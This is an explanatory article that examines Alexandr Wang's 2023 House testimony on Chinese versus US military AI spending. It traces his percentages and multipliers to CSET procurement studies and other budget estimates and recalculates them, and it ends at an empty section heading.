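# Alexandr Wang's 2023 testimony that China outspends the Pentagon on military AI

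## What Wang told Congress in July 2023

On 18 July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were spending 1 to 2 percent of their budget on artificial intelligence (AI), while the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) was spending 0.1 to 0.2 percent. He also said that China was on course to spend about three times as much on AI that year as the US government, and he called AI "China's Apollo Project". The claims were later repeated in the press and in Congress, and used to argue that the United States is in an AI arms race with China. The percentages trace back to a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the threefold claim to a commercial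 market forecast. Wang named neither source in his opening statement or in the answer where he gave the percentages.

The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation held the 90-minute hearing, titled "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield". The official transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the hearing, and Ro Khanna of California was the senior Democrat. Wang testified alongside Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. The members needed little persuading that China was a threat. Before any witness spoke, Gallagher predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI "for evil" if it won the competition, and Khanna mentioned a nearly tenfold Chinese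 lead, as a percentage of military budgets.

Wang, then 26, had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded Scale in 2016. The company's main business was labelling images and text so that AI models could learn from them. Some 240,000 people around the world did this work through Scale's platform, according to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023), a profile published the month before the hearing. Wang was already well known in Congress. Gallagher called him a real friend, "not like fake D.C. friends", and Wang had twice briefed the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher also chaired.

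Wang no longer runs Scale. Meta invested $14 billion in the company, according to *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (The News International, 2026), and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg chose him to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described how Zuckerberg came to hire him.

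### The figures on paper

Wang submitted a long written statement to Congress and then spoke for five minutes, as witnesses usually do. His figures differ between the two.

Wang wrote that in 2020 the PLA spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion on AI, while the Pentagon spent between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. He described China as ahead "both in absolute terms and proportionally". He put the PLA's AI spending at 1 to 1.5 percent of its military budget and China's lead, relative to the size of the two budgets, at "ten times".

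Those are two separate claims, and one can be true without the other. Suppose country A has a military budget of $100 billion and spends 1 percent of it, or $1 billion, on AI. Country B has a budget of $1,000 billion and spends 0.2 percent, or $2 billion. A's share is five times B's, but B spends twice as much money. The share is a rough guide to how highly a military ranks AI against ships, fuel and salaries. The dollar amount is a better guide to how many chips and engineers it can pay for, though still a rough one, since prices and wages differ between countries.

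Because the American military budget is much larger than China's, a tenfold Chinese lead in the share spent on AI becomes a much smaller lead in dollars. By Wang's low estimates, China spent twice as much as the Pentagon, and his high estimates give almost the same ratio. The ratio falls to 1.2 if the lowest Chinese figure is compared with the highest American one, and rises to 3.4 if the highest Chinese figure is compared with the lowest American one.

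Wang had used the low end of that range at a summit that Scale organised for government officials. Bloomberg (2023) reported that he compared "at least" $1.6 billion for the PLA in 2020 with roughly $1.3 billion for the Pentagon, a Chinese lead of less than 25%. He concluded there, as in his written statement, that China was investing more both in absolute terms and relative to its budget.

### The figures aloud

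In his five-minute opening, Wang told the subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" in 2023, and a little later that even with a record budget request "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". He gave none of the dollar ranges. His first statement compared China with the whole US government, military and civilian together. He then gave examples of what the PLA was buying (autonomous drone swarms, adaptive radar, autonomous vehicles) and said that China had launched more than 79 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, since 2020. He went on to the Apollo line after that.

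Wang gave the percentages only when questioned. Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, thought the threefold figure was incomplete. He pointed out that the United States has many private investors putting money into AI, and he thought China could not match them because "they don't have a private industry". He asked how the two countries compared when government and private money were added together.

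The premise about China was wrong, and Wang did not correct it, although later in the hearing he mentioned reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and other Chinese firms had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year. The question was still a good one, because a comparison of government budgets leaves out most of what American companies do.

Wang conceded the point, telling McCormick that large technology companies, venture capital funds and businesses around the world were investing "billions and billions" and that the American total was "an incredible sum". He gave no Chinese total and did not say which country invested more. "I don't think we should rest easy on that," he said, because military uses of AI would matter in their own right and the country needed military leadership as well as economic dominance. He therefore turned to investment in military AI, where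 he saw a large disparity. "That is where China is investing 3X more," he said.

Wang then told McCormick that "the PLA is spending somewhere between 1 to 2 percent of their overall budget" on AI, while the Pentagon was spending "somewhere between .1 and .2 percent of our budget". McCormick called this a good point and said it was interesting to see private companies, "including yourself", pair up with the Pentagon. He used the rest of his time to warn about Iran and Russia.

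| | Written statement | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the military figures | 2020 | No year, present tense |
| PLA share of budget spent on AI | 1 to 1.5 percent | 1 to 2 percent |
| PLA spending on AI | $1.6 to 2.7 billion | No dollar figure |
| Pentagon spending on AI | $0.8 to 1.3 billion | No dollar figure |
| China's lead in military AI dollars | About 2 times, comparing like ends of the ranges | "3X" |

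Wang used "3X" for two different comparisons. In his opening statement it compared China with the entire US government, and in his answer to McCormick it compared military AI alone. The written figures can just barely produce a military ratio of three, if Chinese spending is near the top of its range and American spending is at the bottom. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Wang was answering without notes and repeated a number he had used a few minutes earlier. McCormick had asked about total money, but Wang gave him a military ratio larger than the written statement supports and a pair of percentages, which cannot answer a question about totals.

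Listeners who heard "is spending" also had no way of knowing that Wang's percentages came from 2020 figures, which were three years old by July 2023. American spending had changed since then. The Cipher Brief's *Data is "Ammo in AI Warfare* reported a week later that Wang had welcomed the administration's request for $1.8 billion for Pentagon AI, up from $1.3 billion that year. The request was nearly 40 percent above the top of his own 2020 range for the Pentagon. Chinese spending had presumably changed as well.

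### The American lead, and what Wang wanted done

Wang also saw American advantages. When Gallagher asked how the two sides compared, he said that the best AI scientists want to work in the United States, that the transformer (the design underlying modern language models) and ChatGPT are American inventions, and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is an American company. The US military also has the world's largest fleet of hardware, and he thought the data from it could give the country an "insurmountable" advantage if the Pentagon collected it properly. When William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that privacy protections might hold the country back, Wang replied that democratic values were an advantage. He expected the Chinese government to hold back language models because they are hard to censor.

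Wang worried about what happens after a technology is invented. He told Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, that Americans had invented the original techniques of computer vision, but China then "quickly raced ahead" by funding an industry to build facial recognition and using it to repress the Uyghurs. He said Chinese companies and universities now dominated the field's international rankings. I think a sceptical reader would find this a better argument for urgency than the spending ratios, because it is about what China did with a technology and would hold even if every budget figure were wrong.

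Wang proposed a five-part plan he called "AI Overmatch". He said Congress should spend more on AI and fund new "pathfinder" projects, because by his account none had begun since Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme then more than six years old. He said the Pentagon should gather its data in one central repository and prepare it for training AI, test AI systems before using them, and train its workforce.

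Scale had something to sell under most of these headings, and more money for military AI would widen the market for its products and services. Its core business was preparing and labelling data, which Wang told the members it already did for the government. He mentioned an evaluation platform that Scale was building for language models. Scale's link to pathfinder projects is looser, though it was working on data for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle. Wang also told the subcommittee that Scale had already worked with the Pentagon on training. He promoted Donovan, Scale's software that lets military analysts ask a language model about reports, databases and satellite images.

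How much Scale was earning from the government in 2023 is uncertain. Scale AI announced in January 2022 that it had won a place in a Pentagon AI testing agreement with a ceiling of $249 million, but C4ISRNET (2022) reported that the agreement included 79 vendors, each with a contract worth up to $15 million. DataRobot (2022), Mahmoudian's employer, announced that it was one of them. Scale also had an Army contract for labelled datasets, worth up to $90.8 million according to GovConWire. Semafor cited a Forbes estimate of about $60 million in government contracts to date, and found that Scale had spent over $1 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

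The business has grown since. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on an agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, eight months after awarding it (Harris, 2026, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*).

The subcommittee knew about Wang's commercial interest. He listed his Pentagon customers in his opening statement, and Gallagher remarked that the department "is a customer of yours". A supplier may know more than most people about what its customer lacks. Wang's commercial interest is a good reason to trace the figures to their sources, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

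A trade newsletter traced one of Wang's figures within days. He told the members at least six times that the Pentagon generates 22 terabytes of data a day, and he based his hopes for an American data advantage partly on that number. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* found that it came from a 2017 meeting, where an Air Force general was describing only his service's surveillance and reconnaissance systems. Scale confirmed on 21 July that Wang's figure came from an article that had wrongly applied it to the whole department. The true total was probably much higher, so the mistake did not help his case that the Pentagon was wasting data. The number was also six years old, but Wang presented it as current. His spoken testimony similarly omitted the year that the written version gave for the PLA's share of spending.

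## The Chinese procurement records behind the 1 to 2 percent

China publishes its total defence budget but not how much of it goes to AI. The range in Wang's written statement, $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, matches one in *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET report by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (October 2021), and his percentages come from dividing that range by a military budget. The report bases the lower figure on procurement notices, the published records of what a military wants to buy or has bought, and takes the upper figure from an older CSET paper about research.

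### Counting the contracts

CSET had collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and China's state-owned arms companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many were only requests for prices or invitations to bid. CSET was looking for notices that a supplier had won a contract, and found 18,354 that were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. The goods ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones.

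They searched the names of these contracts for 14 keywords, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "intelligent", "unmanned", "robot" and "learning", and got 523 matches. Many had nothing to do with AI, because the Chinese word for learning also appears in contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched contracts for drilling equipment. After checking names and descriptions by hand, they discarded 180 contracts and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the 18,354.

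The study still defined AI broadly. It counted contracts for off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but excluded those for drone-making moulds and "intelligent welding systems". The 343 contracts it counted include a phone network, a packaging system for bullets and bulk data on the positions of ships. About a third of them (121) concern intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and the study could not determine how many of those vehicles use machine learning. It included unmanned and autonomous systems along with AI because Chinese defence engineers often use the words for the two kinds of system interchangeably, and a contract's title rarely shows which kind is meant.

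### From contracts to dollars

To estimate spending from the contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues started with China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion. Equipment accounted for 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year for which they had a breakdown. They assumed that this share had not changed, which gave an equipment budget of about $86 billion, and then took 1.9 percent of it.

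| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public contract awards, April to November 2020 | 18,354 | Count |
| AI-related awards | 343 | Count, after keyword search and the authors' judgement |
| Value of the 205 AI-related awards with a price | $49 million | Sum of stated prices |
| Official defence budget, 2021 | $209 billion | Chinese government |
| Equipment's share of the budget | 41 percent | 2017 figure, assumed still to hold |
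| AI's share of equipment money | 1.9 percent | Assumed equal to AI's share of contracts |
| PLA spending on AI | $1.6 billion a year | Calculation from the three rows above |

The $49 million was the only AI spending the authors could see directly. It covered 205 contracts, which ranged from $1,300 for an alarm to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data and averaged about $240,000. If the 138 contracts without a price cost the same on average, and spending continued at the same rate for the other four months of the year, the annual total would be about $120 million, or one-thirteenth of the estimate.

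An endnote in the report mistakenly values the 205 contracts at 3.5 billion RMB, or roughly $500 million, which is about ten times too high. The same note gives an average of 1.6 million RMB per contract, which would make the total about 330 million RMB, close to the $49 million.

The weakest step is treating a share of contracts as a share of money. This works only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average contract for everything else. Suppose a navy signs 100 contracts. Two for AI software and 97 for supplies cost $240,000 each, and one for a warship costs $500 million. AI accounts for 2 percent of the contracts but about 0.1 percent of the money.

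Contracts on the scale of the warship are mostly missing from CSET's data. CSET thought China's major weapons programmes were probably secret or otherwise absent from the records. Even if all 18,354 public awards had averaged $240,000, they would total $4.4 billion, less than a tenth of what the PLA would have spent on equipment in eight months by CSET's estimate. The calculation therefore applies a percentage from a small and rather mundane part of Chinese military purchasing to the rest, including the warships.

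Another problem is that the PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the public contracts. State-owned arms companies and their subsidiaries awarded most of the others, and the PLA may pay for those purchases only indirectly, in the price of a finished weapon.

### Too low or too high?

CSET called the $1.6 billion a "floor", the least the PLA was likely to be spending. About a quarter of the notices it collected were confidential or secret, and CSET expected the most expensive AI projects to be secret too. It also noted that much of the money for a young technology goes into research, which a count of off-the-shelf purchases misses.

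About one in 20 of the service branches' own contracts (188 of 3,726) was related to AI. Applying that 5 percent to the $86 billion gives $4.3 billion, or about 2 percent of the official budget. The proportion ranged from 3.9 percent in the Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, to 8.5 percent in the Ground Force. Among all other buyers it was only 1.1 percent, which would give $0.9 billion. The overall figure of 1.9 percent averages these two different groups, and it isn't clear which better represents the PLA's equipment budget. The service branches are closer to the fighting, but some of their samples are small. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has only 69 contracts in the data, four of them for AI.

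The broad keywords, on the other hand, raise the estimate. Leaving out all 121 vehicle contracts would cut the share to 1.2 percent and the estimate to about $1 billion. That probably excludes too much, since some of those contracts were for AI-related work such as collision avoidance and control software for drone swarms. But it would be odd to count a remotely piloted drone with no machine learning on board as AI spending, and the contract titles often don't show which kind of work was involved.

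It is therefore hard to say whether $1.6 billion is a floor. The calculation already allows for secret contracts, because the $86 billion is meant to cover all equipment, secret or not, and Fedasiuk and colleagues assigned 1.9 percent of all of it to AI. The figure is a floor only if AI's true share of that money is at least 1.9 percent, a condition they stated in an endnote. Secret AI projects would raise the share, but secret spending on submarines and missiles would lower it. Their broader conclusion, that the PLA spends in the "low billions" of dollars a year on AI, is less precise and easier to accept.

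### The $2.7 billion ceiling

The upper figure comes from *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), not from procurement notices. The paper tried to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had almost no direct evidence of the military share, so they looked for a gap in the accounts.

China's Ministry of Finance reported 832.7 billion RMB of spending on science and technology that year, but its line items accounted for only 523.9 billion. Earlier scholarship had treated such undisclosed science spending as military. Acharya and Arnold thought it "highly unlikely" that all of the missing 308.8 billion RMB went to defence, but they assumed it did to get an upper limit. Based on an analysis of 2011 spending, they then assumed that about 60 percent of the money went to research and development, which came to about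 185 billion RMB, or $27 billion.

The last step was to guess how much of this went to AI. They had no military data, so they borrowed a range of 1 to 10 percent from civilian programmes. The low end came from grants for basic research. The high end came from official calls for research proposals. Projects involving AI accounted for 3 percent of the money in those calls under a strict definition, and 13 percent under a broader one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. They lowered the 13 to 10 because much of that money probably went on hardware.

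Ten percent of $27 billion is $2.7 billion, and one percent is $270 million, which Acharya and Arnold rounded to $300 million. They attached "very low certainty" to the whole range, said the true amount was "possibly much less" than the ceiling, and asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own.

Fedasiuk and colleagues repeated the words "and possibly much less" when they quoted the ceiling. They later wrote that *if* the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year, its AI spending is about on par with that of the US military. Wang's written statement omitted the "if" and presented the two numbers as a range for 2020.

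The two estimates don't work well as a range because one is a minimum for equipment purchases and the other is a maximum for research spending two years earlier. If the two kinds of spending did not overlap, it would make more sense to add them, which gives a total between $1.9 billion and $4.3 billion. Wang's figures could therefore be too low, though they could also be too high because of how CSET converted contracts into spending figures.

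### Dividing by the military budget

The percentage also depends on the figure used for China's total military spending. Wang used $178 billion, roughly China's official budget for 2020. Outside estimates are higher because the official budget leaves out several kinds of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms and military budgets, put the 2020 total at $252 billion.

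China's estimated military spending still exceeds its official budget. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the official 2025 budget at about $246.5 billion. SIPRI (2026) estimated that China spent $336 billion that year, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated a similar $341 billion. In December 2024, the Pentagon estimated that real spending was 40 to 90 percent above the published budget, according to Bertuca (2024) in *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*. A year later, according to CSIS, it thought the excess might be 32 to 63 percent.

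The AI spending figure is from around 2020, so it should be divided by the 2020 budget rather than the 2025 one. The Pentagon's percentages can be applied to the 2020 budget, assuming China was understating its spending by about as much then.

| Total military budget | Share if AI spending was $1.6 billion | Share if AI spending was $2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $178 billion (Wang) | 0.9 percent | 1.5 percent |
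| $209 billion (official, 2021) | 0.8 percent | 1.3 percent |
| $252 billion (SIPRI, 2020) | 0.6 percent | 1.1 percent |
| $290 billion (Wang's total plus 63 percent) | 0.6 percent | 0.9 percent |
| $338 billion (Wang's total plus 90 percent) | 0.5 percent | 0.8 percent |

The last row may overstate the correction, because the Pentagon accounted for purchasing power as well as exchange rates in its 2024 range. Prices are lower in China, so adjusting for purchasing power raises the dollar value of a sum in RMB. The AI figures have not been adjusted this way, and a fair share would require the same method for both numbers.

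Wang's written range of 1 to 1.5 percent fits the first row, with the lower end rounded up from 0.9 percent. CSET's method puts AI at 1.9 percent of 41 percent of the official budget, or 0.8 percent regardless of the budget's size. The share comes to 0.9 percent with Wang's total because that total is for a different year, and CSET calculated its $1.6 billion from the larger 2021 budget.

No row reaches the 2 percent Wang cited aloud. He may have been rounding loosely or thinking of CSET's 1.9 percent, which is a share of contracts. Using the service branches' 5 percent would give about 2 percent of the official budget, but CSET never made that calculation and there is no sign that Wang did.

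### Later studies of PLA purchasing

CSET has since studied Chinese procurement records again, with much more data. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that stated a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Most of the contracts were small, much as in 2020.

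The visible total is far larger than the $49 million of 2020, but the difference is not evidence of growth, because the newer study covers a longer period, uses a much longer list of keywords, including virtual reality and the "Internet of Things", and used a language model to help decide which notices were about AI. Comparing the same months within the newer data is safer. Between May and December 2023 the PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards, and in the same months of 2024 it published 1,249, a rise of 20 percent (the study reports 16). Their combined value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Full years can't be compared because a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 is missing.

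These sums are tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars. McFaul and colleagues warned that their data exclude secret documents, almost certainly understate what the defence sector buys, and may not be representative. They were mainly interested in the suppliers. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the military still led the list, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms reporting no state ownership.

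The most detailed picture of what the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposals, which describe a product and invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. In one, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought ways to detect American ships and submarines, tools for making and spotting deepfakes, and software to predict political unrest from news and social media.

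Many of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the authors took as a sign that they were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also couldn't tell whether the PLA ended up with anything that worked, since a request records only what a buyer hoped to get. The documents are no longer online, and the authors withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so outsiders can't easily check the examples. The contract data behind the 2021 report, however, are on CSET's public GitHub page.

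A keyword count may also miss spending on computer chips. John Costello of WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found that export-controlled Nvidia chips kept appearing in PLA procurement records despite successive American restrictions. Sellers often hid the chips inside servers described as Chinese, and some military buyers rented computing power instead of buying it. A notice for an ordinary-looking server might well contain none of the keywords used to identify AI spending.

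None of these studies gives a new total for PLA spending on AI, and there seems to be no newer public estimate. Repeating CSET's 2021 calculation with the official 2025 budget would give about $1.9 billion. The increase would come entirely from the larger budget, because the calculation would still use the 1.9 percent from 2020 and the 41 percent from 2017.

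## The US budget figures and the tenfold comparison

The US figure in Wang's comparison has to be estimated, because the Pentagon's budget has no line for AI. Acquisition Talk (2019), a blog about defence purchasing, pointed out that AI projects are scattered across many programmes, which makes the total hard to calculate. Published estimates for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020) range from under $1 billion to about $4 billion.

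Wang's range for the Pentagon, $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, matches one that Fedasiuk and colleagues gave alongside their Chinese figures in the CSET report. They cited two 2020 studies for US spending rather than making a new estimate. One was by the analyst Chad Peltier, and the other was a CSET study that Fedasiuk had worked on.

### Where the $0.8 to 1.3 billion comes from

Both studies used the Pentagon's budget justification books, in which the armed services tell Congress what each research and development programme is for and what it will cost. In *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, Peltier (2020) labelled 1,200 programmes by hand under headings such as AI, autonomy and hypersonic weapons. Peltier then used a random forest, a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, to sort the remaining 10,000 or so by the words in their descriptions. The resulting estimates for fiscal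 2020 were $1.36 billion for AI and $3.5 billion for autonomous and swarming systems.

Each programme went into a single category, even if it paid for several technologies, and Peltier presented the results as a rough estimate. For fiscal 2021 the model classified $1.98 billion as AI research, while the Pentagon reported $841 million. Peltier took the gap as a sign of false positives, but the Pentagon may also have been counting narrowly. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) reports that $800 million of that year's request was for Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the lead office for military AI.

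Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, searched the books for keywords instead. Their search covered basic, applied and advanced research but not the later stages of development. Of 2,312 research items, 287 matched their AI keywords and 789 matched their autonomy keywords.

Estimating the cost of the matches was harder. A large programme may contain only a few items about AI, so counting its whole budget overstates the total, but counting only the matching items understates it, because many projects don't break their costs down that far. Adding up whole programmes gives about $2.0 billion for AI research in fiscal 2020, and the study's most generous method gives $4.1 billion. Konaev and colleagues concluded that no single estimate was adequate, and suggested treating the totals more as a guide to the military's priorities than as a measure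 of its spending.

Neither of those totals appears in the range that Wang used for 2020. The low end, $0.8 billion, seems to come from the study's introduction, which quotes the Pentagon's fiscal 2021 request of $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. The $800 million covered little more than two organisations. The equivalent figures for fiscal 2020 were $927 million for AI and $3.7 billion for autonomy. The high end, $1.3 billion, is presumably Peltier's text-classifier estimate of $1.36 billion, rounded down.

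| Count of Pentagon AI money, fiscal 2020 | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's own figure | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven | $0.9 billion |
| Peltier | Research and development programmes classed as AI | $1.4 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues, whole programmes | Early-stage research only | $2.0 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues, maximum | Early-stage research only | $4.1 billion |
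| Bloomberg Government | Unclassified research and development related to AI | $4 billion |

The $4 billion in the last row comes from Cornillie's analysis for Bloomberg Government. *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* included later stages of development. Cornillie noticed that the number of AI programmes had grown sharply in a year and wondered whether agencies were relabelling old work to improve their chances of funding, so the figure may be too high. Even so, this count of American AI research, published four years before the hearing, was well above the $2.7 billion Wang gave as the top of the PLA's range.

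### Drones on one side only

The bigger problem is that Wang left out part of the sentence in the CSET report that gives the $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion figure. In that sentence, Fedasiuk and colleagues added that the Pentagon had spent a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems.

The Chinese count includes autonomous systems, and 35 percent of its contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. According to an endnote, analysts of the American budget usually treat autonomy as separate from AI. Wang was therefore comparing Chinese spending on AI and autonomous systems with American spending on AI alone.

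Adding the American drones or removing the Chinese ones would fix this. The table shows both corrections, using military budgets of $178 billion for China and $693 billion for the United States. The ratios in the first two rows compare low estimates with low estimates and high with high.

| Comparison for 2020 | China | United States | China's dollars as a multiple of US dollars | China's share as a multiple of US share |
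|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's: broad count for China, narrow for the US | $1.6–2.7 billion (0.9–1.5%) | $0.8–1.3 billion (0.12–0.19%) | 2.0–2.1 | 7.8–8.1 |
| Broad count for both | $1.6–2.7 billion (0.9–1.5%) | $2.5–4.8 billion (0.36–0.69%) | 0.6 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Narrow count for both | About $1.0 billion (0.6%) | $0.8–1.3 billion (0.12–0.19%) | 0.8–1.3 | 3–5 |

Even on Wang's own terms, China's share is about eight times the American share, not ten, and its spending in dollars is about twice as high, not the "3X" he gave aloud. Rounding accounts for the tenfold figure. At the low end, China's share of 0.90 percent rounds to 1 and the American share of 0.115 percent rounds to 0.1, a ratio of ten.

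The United States spent 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as China when both countries' spending is counted broadly. China spent more only if the highest estimate of its spending ($2.7 billion) is compared with the lowest American estimate ($2.5 billion). The share of its military budget that China spent on AI was still a little over twice the American share.

The narrow count is less reliable because excluding every vehicle contract also excludes some AI work. There is also no way to remove drone spending from the $2.7 billion, so the row has only one Chinese figure. The narrow count suggests that the two militaries were spending similar amounts on AI itself.

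Much of China's lead in share comes from its smaller military budget. The American budget was 3.9 times China's, so China's lead in share is its lead in AI dollars multiplied by 3.9. If both militaries had spent $2 billion on AI, China's share would have been 1.1 percent and America's 0.3 percent, almost a fourfold difference despite equal spending. The eightfold lead in Wang's figures is 3.9 multiplied by a dollar lead of about two, and the dollar lead disappears once both counts include drones.

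Even on the broad count, the Chinese and American figures do not cover quite the same things. The Chinese $1.6 billion is an estimate of equipment purchases, while Peltier's figures, which seem to be the source of the upper American ones, cover research and development. Those research figures therefore exclude American purchases of finished drones, although the Chinese count includes off-the-shelf drones. Adding research, which the $1.6 billion excludes, brings the Chinese total to between $1.9 billion and $4.3 billion, much closer to the American range but still below it.

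A different count of US spending widens the gap again. Konaev and colleagues' item-by-item costs for AI and autonomy, counting the overlap once, average about $5.8 billion a year from fiscal 2018 to 2020 for early-stage research alone. Their autonomy keywords, such as "algorithm", "automatic", "robot" and "unmanned", resemble the ones CSET later applied to Chinese contracts, but their total is probably too high for a fair comparison. They searched full descriptions, where a stray keyword is more likely than in a contract title, while the CSET team removed irrelevant Chinese contracts by hand.

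### CSET's own conclusion was parity

CSET described the PLA's investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". It did not claim a tenfold gap or any Chinese lead. In the body of the report, Fedasiuk and colleagues called the two militaries' investment "likely on par", after warning that the countries differ in how they define AI and how much they disclose about their spending.

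"On par" is a loose but defensible summary of such uncertain numbers, because the Chinese range lies above the narrow American range and mostly below the broad one.

In a November 2021 Politico article, *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, Fedasiuk wrote that the American military budget was still $500 billion larger than China's, but that the two countries spent "roughly the same amount on military AI". This implies that China spent a larger share of its military budget on AI, but he drew no conclusion from the figures about who was ahead.

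The press mostly got this right at the time. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* (2021) opened by reporting that the PLA appeared to be spending about as much as the US military. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* (2021) had a more alarming headline, and its summary suggested that the PLA might be spending more. But the article gave both American ranges, including the one for unmanned and autonomous systems, so a careful reader could have added them up.

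In *Written Statement*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, Wang (2023) repeated his claim that China had spent "10x more" than the United States on military AI in 2020, "proportionally", and cited the CSET report as his source in a footnote. The report contains no such figure. In the same statement, Wang corrected a different number from the July hearing, the 22 terabytes of data a day, which he now attributed to Air Force surveillance work as of 2017, but he left the tenfold claim unchanged.

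### Hidden spending and lower prices

The best defense of Wang's claim is that the published numbers understate China's effort. This argument has three versions, which support his claim to different degrees.

China's real military spending is higher than its official budget, by as much as 63 percent on the Pentagon's more recent estimate. If AI received the same share of the undisclosed money as of the published budget, Chinese AI spending in 2020 would have been $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion, about equal to the American total on a broad count. AI's share of China's military spending would not change, because both amounts would have grown by the same proportion.

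Hidden spending would raise the share only if an unusually large part of it went to AI, and that part would have to be very large to support the tenfold claim. On a broad count, a tenfold lead in share would require the PLA to have spent $6.4 billion to $12.3 billion on AI in 2020, at least four times CSET's estimates. This can't be ruled out, since nobody outside China can see the secret contracts. But Wang offered no evidence for it, and he himself cited CSET's range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion.

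Cornillie and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, counted only unclassified US research. According to CRS figures reported by The Cipher Brief, unclassified Pentagon investment in AI had grown over five years from $600 million to a proposed $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021. A full comparison with China would also have to include classified American work, and there is no public figure for its size either.

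Lower Chinese prices are a stronger point, at least for comparisons in dollars. An endnote in the CSET report puts the purchasing power of China's currency at more than four times that of the dollar, but this seems to be a misreading of the OECD figures it cites. Those figures show that a little over four RMB bought in China what one dollar bought in the United States. Since a dollar traded for about seven RMB, money went roughly 1.7 times as far in China.

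Multiplying the Chinese figures by 1.7 gives $2.7 billion to $4.6 billion, again about level with the American total on a broad count. The same adjustment would raise China's lead on Wang's mismatched count from two times to about 3.4 times, close to his "3X", though there is no sign that he made it.

The full 1.7 adjustment is probably too large for AI spending. It reflects prices across the whole economy, and Fedasiuk and colleagues warned that such measures don't capture the cost of military goods. According to Fedasiuk's Politico article, most of the advanced chips in the Chinese military AI systems they studied were American designs made in Taiwan, and China presumably gets no domestic discount on those. The adjustment also doesn't change AI's share of the budget, since it applies to both AI spending and the total.

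Correcting in full for both secrecy and lower prices could put China ahead, at $4.4 billion to $7.5 billion, or 1.6 to 1.8 times the American total on a broad count. This estimate relies on two generous assumptions and leaves out classified American spending. It is a reasonable upper estimate of a Chinese lead in real resources, and even then China's share is only a little over twice the American one.

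Wang could also point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of integrating its civilian and military technology industries. More than 60 percent of the 273 AI suppliers CSET identified were private companies. Fedasiuk wrote that firms contributing to military modernisation receive extensive research subsidies and tax breaks. If a civilian ministry pays to develop a drone controller and the PLA then buys it cheaply, the military budget includes only the purchase price.

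Civilian AI spending that benefits the military is hard to quantify, and the United States has it too. The Pentagon buys technology, including Scale's, that private investors paid to develop, and Wang told the subcommittee that American private investment in AI was enormous. A fair comparison would have to include civilian money on both sides, which might well favour the United States.

### American spending since 2020

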